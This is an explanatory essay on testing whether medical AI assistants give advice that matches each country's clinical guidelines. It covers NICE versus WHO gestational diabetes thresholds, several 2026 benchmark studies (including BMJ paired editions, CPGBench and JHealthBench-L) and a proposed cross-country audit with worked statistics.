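Her question isn't urgent, and she has said where she is. NICE's 2015 thresholds are 5.6 before the drink and 7.8 two hours after it, so in England she doesn't have gestational diabetes. The WHO's 2013 thresholds are 5.1 and 8.5, and one high result is enough for a diagnosis, so under the WHO's criteria she does. The WHO's threshold is lower before the drink and NICE's is lower after it, so a woman with results of 5.0 and 8.0 would have the diagnosis in England but not under these two WHO thresholds.

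In a country that uses the WHO's criteria, she would probably get advice on her diet and a device to test her glucose at home. In England she would continue with ordinary antenatal care. Her next step differs, so under step 4 the difference is material. No legal question arises, and the assistant could reply:

> Your results are below the levels that NICE uses to diagnose gestational diabetes in England, which are 5.6 before the drink and 7.8 after two hours. You can carry on with your usual antenatal care. The WHO uses a lower level for the first test, 5.1, so some other countries would diagnose gestational diabetes and offer advice on diet and glucose testing. If that worries you, you could ask your midwife whether changing what you eat would help.

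Reasonable people could disagree about the last two sentences. GEMS, a trial in New Zealand published in 2022, randomly assigned 4,061 women to the WHO's criteria or to higher thresholds, including 5.5 for the first test. Under the WHO's criteria 15.3 per cent of the women were diagnosed, compared with 6.1 per cent under the higher thresholds, but the share of babies who were large for their age was almost the same, at 8.8 and 8.9 per cent respectively. A developer could conclude that mentioning the WHO would worry many pregnant women for little benefit, and tell the assistant to leave it out unless the user asks.

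Another developer could point to the women in the trial whose results, like hers, fell between the two sets of thresholds. Among these women, 6.2 per cent of those whom doctors diagnosed and treated had a large baby, compared with 18 per cent of those who went untreated. That comparison covers fewer than 400 women, so the true benefit could be much smaller. Even so, she can discuss a change of diet with her midwife without a formal diagnosis.

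The case for telling her seems slightly stronger, provided the assistant does it briefly and after the English answer. A developer who chooses otherwise should write "mention only if asked" into step 4, so that the answer doesn't vary between patients.

The case would also make a good worked example in a specification. OpenAI publishes pairs of acceptable and unacceptable answers to show where a boundary lies, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones are too easy to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This case has two wrong answers that would look reasonable to a careless engineer. "You have gestational diabetes" applies the WHO's threshold to a patient whose midwife uses a different one. "Your results are completely normal" states as a fact about her body something that depends on where England chose to set its threshold.

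## Paired guideline editions and a Japanese test: checking the behaviour

A developer who adopts the specimen rule still has to check whether the model follows it. In November 2026, Bergamaschi and colleagues at Google published a test of the rule's main requirement, that the advice should change when the patient's country does. They built the test from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians with separate US and international editions.

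### One patient, two editions

The team used 82 topics on which the two editions make different recommendations. A Gemini model compared each pair of texts and listed the differences that would change a doctor's decision, such as a diagnostic threshold, a first-choice drug or a maximum dose. The team told it to ignore differences in spelling, units and drug names, such as "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol". The model then checked each difference against both full texts and discarded any that would not lead two doctors to act differently.

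For each remaining difference, the model generated a vignette about a patient whose correct care depends on that difference. This produced 731 vignettes, each with a US version and an international version. Each version states where the patient is and has its own reference answer.

One pair concerns a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and an otherwise low risk of heart disease. The US edition recommends a moderate-intensity statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. In the international edition, which follows NICE here, the doctor calculates her 10-year risk with QRISK3 and routinely offers a statin if it is 10 per cent or higher. Her risk is 4.5 per cent, so she should be prescribed a statin in Chicago but not routinely offered one in Leeds. A model that always recommended a statin would be right in the US version and wrong in the international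 one, and an average score across both would hide the error.

### How a model marked the answers

Seven Gemini models answered every version five times. A grader model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each answer with the reference and scored it from 1 to 4. An answer scores 4 if its plan matches the recommendation or is an acceptable alternative, 3 if the plan is suboptimal but safe, 2 if it has a clinically significant fault, and 1 if it is dangerous. Adherence is the share of answers that score 4.

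On 200 other vignettes, the grader gave the same score as a physician 89 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the physicians gave 158 of the 200 plans the top score, so a grader that gave every plan the top score would have agreed with them 79 per cent of the time. The team had also tuned the grader's instructions on the same ratings, and the physicians saw an earlier machine rating before giving their own. No physicians have checked the grader on the regional vignettes.

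Gemini models therefore wrote the questions, answered them and marked the answers. Models from one family may share misunderstandings, so if Gemini misread a British criterion when it wrote a reference answer, another Gemini model could make the same mistake and get full marks. Shared errors would probably hide a preference for American guidance more often than create a false one, but they make the absolute scores less trustworthy.

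The international edition also draws on US guidelines, along with guidelines from Britain, Europe, Oceania and elsewhere. It isn't any country's official guidance, so a good score on it doesn't show that an answer is right in France or Kenya. BMJ's licence prevents Google from releasing the vignettes, so outsiders cannot rerun the test.

### Search, the right edition and the wrong one

The 11.1-point gap in favour of the US versions, mentioned earlier, is for models without any documents. The table shows average adherence in per cent. The first two rows are calculated from the published averages and gains.

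| | US versions | International versions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 69.2 | 58.1 | 11.1 |
| Web search | 68.8 | 62.3 | 6.5 |
| Matching edition supplied | 82.4 | 77.0 | 5.4 |

The prompts named the country, so the models did not have to infer it. They either lacked the international recommendation or didn't apply it. Web search raised adherence by 4.2 points on the international versions and barely changed it on the US ones. Supplying the matching guideline edition raised adherence on the international versions by 18.9 points, in line with the gains from attached guidelines in the 30-vignette imaging study.

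Even then, nearly a quarter of the international answers fell short. This may be partly because a full guideline covers many kinds of patient, and the model can follow recommendations meant for a different kind. On a separate set of 3,200 US vignettes, Gemini 3.8 Flash adhered to 92.4 per cent of recommendations when it had the full text and 96.2 per cent when it had only the relevant section. An assistant should therefore retrieve only the section it needs where possible.

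Finding the right text is harder when the diagnosis is uncertain. Allowed to choose up to five topics from a list of 354 titles, Gemini 3.8 Flash found the right one for 97.3 per cent of treatment questions but only 56.1 per cent of questions about diagnosis. A library of local guidelines is least reliable at the start of an illness, when patients are most likely to ask.

All seven models scored lower with the other region's edition than with no document, and out-of-date editions had the same effect in a parallel test. Models that follow supplied documents closely will also follow unsuitable ones, so a search that returns an American page for a patient in Leeds can be worse than no search. The model should therefore apply the specimen rule's check on who issued a document, and when, before using the text.

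### British words, American criteria

On the international versions, some answers mentioned NHS pathways, a 999 ambulance or Hartmann's solution (a drip fluid that American doctors know by another name), but then applied American thresholds or treatments. Bergamaschi and colleagues do not say how often this happened.

The familiar words make the mistake harder to notice. An answer could tell the woman with diabetes to book an appointment with her GP and ask for a statin on the NHS, and the wording would sound right in Leeds even though the recommendation was wrong there. A model probably learns the vocabulary first because "NHS" and "999" appear in far more British texts than a particular treatment threshold does. A test that looked for local phone numbers and drug names would pass such an answer, so the grader has to mark the treatment decision.

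### Recognising a recommendation is easier than applying it

Two editions from one publisher cannot represent the world's guidelines. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,418 guidelines from nine countries or regions and two international organisations. The researchers extracted 32,155 recommendations from them to build a test called CPGBench. For each recommendation, a model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it to a patient.

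Eight models then did two tasks. In the first, they read the whole conversation, picked out any clinical recommendation and named the guideline it came from. In the second, the team ended the conversation just before the clinician gave the recommendation, and each model wrote the next reply. GPT-4o judged whether the reply contained the recommendation. The table shows the results as percentages for four of the models and the range for all eight.

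| | Recognised it | Named the guideline | Applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 29.7 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 13.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 7.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4 | 5.3 | 21.8 |
| All eight models | 71.1–89.6 | 3.6–29.7 | 21.8–63.2 |

Tan and colleagues interpret the difference between the first and last columns as a gap between knowing a guideline and using it. But the first column is weak evidence of knowledge, because the recommendation is already in the conversation and a careful reader who had never seen the guideline could often pick it out.

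The last column may be too harsh. A reply that asked a sensible question first, or gave different but sound advice, would fail because it lacked the expected recommendation. GPT-5 scored 63 per cent, but the other 37 per cent of its replies weren't necessarily bad medicine. The judge was also sometimes too lenient. One guideline recommended the drug tebentafusp for a cancer of the eye, and GPT-4o got credit for mentioning immunotherapy in general.

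An assistant that tells users about disagreements has to name the authorities correctly, so the middle column matters most for it. Most models did best on titles from the United States, Britain and the WHO. Four of the eight could not name any guideline from a small European society for gut disorders.

The team also looked at 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days. Every model recognised these more often than recommendations in general but applied them less often. The newest model tested dates from August 2025, so current assistants probably do better. An assistant that can open a guideline can also copy its title. The results still show why an audit needs separate scores for what the assistant advises and what it cites.

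### Moving a test from one country to another

A developer who wants to test an assistant in a new country may be tempted to translate an existing test. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is an obvious candidate. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own list of criteria written by physicians. A criterion is worth positive points if it describes something a good answer should include, and negative points if it describes an error. A grader model decides which criteria each answer meets:

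score = total points for the criteria met ÷ maximum possible positive points

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) made two Japanese versions of 79 HealthBench conversations between patients and an assistant. One was a plain machine translation. For the other, a model with web search proposed changes to suit Japanese drugs, services and guidelines, and a specialist accepted, rewrote or deleted each one. Two other physicians then reviewed the result, and the research team settled the remaining problems. The final version has 1,022 criteria.

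A cough syrup case that the team used to brief its physicians shows why replacing names isn't enough. The original conversation was in Italian, and one criterion deducted points for a false statement about a medicine's ingredients. Suppose the Italian syrup lacks an ingredient that the Japanese one contains. If a translator changes only the brand name, an assistant will lose points for describing the Japanese syrup correctly. The physicians had to rewrite the criterion so that it still penalised a false statement.

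One conversation, about sudden chest pain, came from Brazil, and the translated criteria required the assistant to give Brazilian emergency numbers. The 18 models answered three times each. None of the 54 answers earned the points for the emergency call under the translated criteria, while 48 did under the criteria localised for Japan. One answer from Claude Opus 5.5, which told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive, scored 0.51 with the translated criteria and 0.84 with the localised criteria.

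### Similar rankings, different verdicts

Despite such errors, the two versions ranked the 18 models in much the same order. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.817. It compares every possible pair of models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Eighteen models make 153 pairs. A tau of 0.817 means that 139 pairs were in the same order in both rankings and 14 were reversed, since (139 − 14) ÷ 153 = 0.817.

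The verdicts on individual criteria were much less stable. To isolate the effect of the criteria, Hisada and colleagues took the 44 cases in which the conversation was identical in both versions and marked the same answers against each version's criteria. Where the wording of a criterion had changed, 17.7 per cent of the verdicts flipped. Some of that is noise, because 7.3 per cent of verdicts flipped even on criteria that were identical in both versions. The changes in wording therefore account for roughly ten of the 17.7 percentage points. Among criteria adapted specifically to Japan, 25.5 per cent of verdicts flipped.

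The rankings barely changed, partly because a bad criterion often lowers every model's score by the same amount, as the Brazilian phone numbers did. Flips in opposite directions also partly cancel out. And the models' average scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.63 on the localised version, while the change of version moved the average score by only 0.027. A hospital could therefore have used the translation to choose the best model and reached nearly the same conclusion, but a developer using it to check whether the chest-pain advice was right for Japan would have been badly misled.

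Some of the flips reflect faults that the physicians found in the original HealthBench criteria, rather than differences between countries, so a test written by physicians still needs other physicians to check it. One criterion deducted eight points for correct instructions to someone waiting for an ambulance. In another case, the criteria both rewarded and penalised suggesting that a woman skip doses of her antidepressant.

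An earlier analysis suggests that the problem extends well beyond 79 conversations. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, used a model to assess all 5,000 HealthBench conversations. The model classified 82.1 per cent of the situations as directly applicable to Japan, but only 39.1 per cent of the marking criteria. The counts suggest that it gave a single label to each conversation's full list of criteria, so one unsuitable item could have caused the whole list to be marked as needing changes. The 39.1 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many individual criteria would work in Japan.

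Researchers in Brazil started from national guidelines instead. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthBench-BR, a set of 1,780 true-or-false statements based on 178 official guidelines. Despite its name, it is not a translation of HealthBench. Half the statements are correct, and the other half each have one detail changed, such as a dose. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On the half of the guidelines reserved for testing, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.3 per cent. A much smaller model scored 59.4 per cent on its own and 90.0 per cent when given passages from the guidelines. True-or-false answers are easy to mark exactly, but they can't show whether an assistant would mention the right dose to a patient who hadn't asked about it.

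### An audit that changes one thing at a time

The specimen rule covers more than any of these tests, including when to ask for a location, when to mention a disagreement and what to cite. An audit could start with a set of invented patients, each written in several versions that differ only in the country, the language and the user's role.

Four countries, three languages and two roles (patient and clinician) give 24 versions of each patient. Three hundred patients would produce 7,200 prompts, and asking each one three times would produce 21,600 answers. A grader model could manage that number, with clinicians marking a sample. JHealthBench-L needed more than 110,000 separate judgements for its 18 main models.

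Each comparison has an expected result:

- When only the country changes, the recommendation should change if local guidance differs and stay the same if it doesn't.
- When only the language changes, the wording will differ but the recommendation should not.
- When only the role changes, a clinician may get doses and dates that a patient doesn't, but the two answers should not contradict each other.

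About a third of the patients should have conditions that all the countries treat alike, so the auditors can tell whether the assistant raises disagreements that don't matter. Other prompts should leave out the country, to check whether the assistant asks for it or states an assumption. Some of these should describe emergencies, in which the assistant should give the urgent advice first. The auditors should also word each patient's prompt in more than one way, because a model may react to a particular phrase.

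The auditors can then calculate five measures.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Local adherence | Answers that match the country's standard ÷ all answers for that country |
| Gap between countries | Local adherence in one country − local adherence in another, for the same patients |
| Correct disclosure | Answers that accurately mention a difference ÷ answers in which the standard requires it |
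| Needless disclosure | Answers that mention a difference ÷ answers in which the standard says it isn't needed |
| Correct citation | Citations to the right, current document that support the statement ÷ all guideline citations |

None of these measures is safe to use alone. A gap of zero could mean that the assistant is equally bad everywhere. An assistant that recited every country's position would score 100 per cent on both correct and needless disclosure. An assistant that cited only one guideline in the whole audit could score 100 per cent on citation, so the auditors should also report how many answers contain a citation. They should list dangerous errors separately, because an average can hide a wrong dose or a false statement about who could go to prison.

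### A gap and its confidence interval

Suppose the audit includes 200 patients whose correct care differs between the United States and England. To keep the arithmetic simple, the assistant answers once for each patient in each country.

| | Right for England | Wrong for England |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the US | 132 | 32 |
| Wrong for the US | 14 | 22 |

Local adherence is 164 ÷ 200 = 82 per cent for the United States and 146 ÷ 200 = 73 per cent for England, so the gap is 9 points. Only the 46 patients with one right and one wrong answer affect it, because the others add the same amount to both countries. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one sample of patients to another, is:

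√(32 + 14 − (32 − 14)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = √44.38 ÷ 200 = 0.033

The 95 per cent confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.033 = 0.025 to 0.155

The data are therefore compatible with a true gap of about 2.5 to 15.5 points. The assistant very probably does worse for England, but the audit doesn't show whether the problem is small or serious. Narrowing the margin to 3 points either way would take about 950 patients. Using the same patients in both countries already narrows the interval, which would run from about 1 to 17 points if the same scores came from two separate groups of 200.

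Three answers about each of 200 patients give less information than one answer about each of 600, because a model that gets a case wrong once tends to get it wrong every time. Bergamaschi and colleagues averaged the five answers to each vignette, then drew 1,000 new samples of vignettes at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. They recalculated adherence for each sample and took the middle 95 per cent of the results as the confidence interval. Auditors can do the same by resampling patients and recalculating the gap between countries each time.

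The interval doesn't include mistakes by the grader. If the grader passes 90 per cent of right answers and fails 90 per cent of wrong ones in both countries, it shrinks every gap by a fifth:

measured gap = true gap × (0.90 + 0.90 − 1)

A measured gap of 9 points would then mean a true gap of about 11. If the grader is less accurate for England than for the United States, it could produce a false gap or hide a real one. Clinicians therefore need to check a sample of its marks in each country.

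### Who should write the standard

Clinicians who practise in a country should write its standard answers. For each patient, two clinicians should write answers independently, and a third should settle disagreements. Disagreements will be common. When pairs of Japanese physicians marked the same answers for JHealthBench-L, they agreed on only 75.6 per cent of the criteria before discussion. A pharmacist should confirm which drugs are on sale, and a lawyer should write the legal parts. Patients should help decide which disclosures are needless, since they would read them.

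A model can prepare the first draft, as one did in Japan, where specialists rewrote only 4.4 per cent of the criteria from scratch. But reviewers found five criteria with foreign assumptions, all of which looked local because they contained a Japanese term. One named a Japanese institution that doesn't provide the service in question. Gemini models made the same mistake with British vocabulary, and a reviewer from another country would probably miss it.

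The developer should not choose the patients, write the standard or supply the only grader. A university or professional society in each country could run the audit, with a grader from a different company. The audit would cost little by the standards of medical research. In Japan, the physicians' work was budgeted at an hour per case and cost about 11,000 yen. At that rate, assessing 300 patients in each of four countries would take around 1,200 hours, though some cases would also need a lawyer. The auditors should publish their methods and some of the cases, but keep the rest private so that developers cannot train a model on the answers.

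### How often to repeat it

The audit should run again whenever the developer changes the model, its instructions or its search system. It should also run on a schedule, because the right answers change over time. BMJ revised 283 of its US topics between December 2025 and September 2026, and Bergamaschi and colleagues found clinically substantive changes in 140 of them, or about 40 per cent of the 354 US topics in their collection. That is roughly one in eight every three months. A changed topic won't always change the answer for a particular patient, but a standard left unchecked for a year would contain many errors.

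A full audit every three months is reasonable. Before each one, the clinicians should check whether any guideline behind the standard has changed. Legal questions need quicker updates because a court can change the rules on abortion pills in a day. The lawyer should update the legal test cases after each ruling, and the auditors should retest them immediately.

### What adherence cannot show about patients

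A high score shows that the assistant's advice matches the local standard, which may itself be out of date or wrong. Even good advice may not make patients healthier, because many minor illnesses get better whatever the doctor prescribes, and patients may not take the medicine. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a later randomised trial of essentially the same system as Penda Health's assistant in Kenya. Treatment plans improved, but treatment failure within 14 days did not fall significantly.

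Vignettes also give the assistant every relevant fact in one message, while a real patient may forget to mention a drug or misread a blood pressure monitor. Marking against a detailed reference can reward long lists of tests, because the model loses points for an omission but often not for an unnecessary scan. In the Google study, nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 vignettes, and their adherence rose from 50.5 to 70.0 per cent after they saw an AI's advice. They mostly added tests, treatments and referrals, some of which might cost more than they are worth.

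To find out whether local guidance helps patients, researchers would have to randomly assign clinics to use the same assistant with or without it. They could count treatment failures, side effects and hospital admissions, as well as the problems local guidance should prevent most directly, such as prescriptions a pharmacy can't fill and scans a hospital has to repeat.
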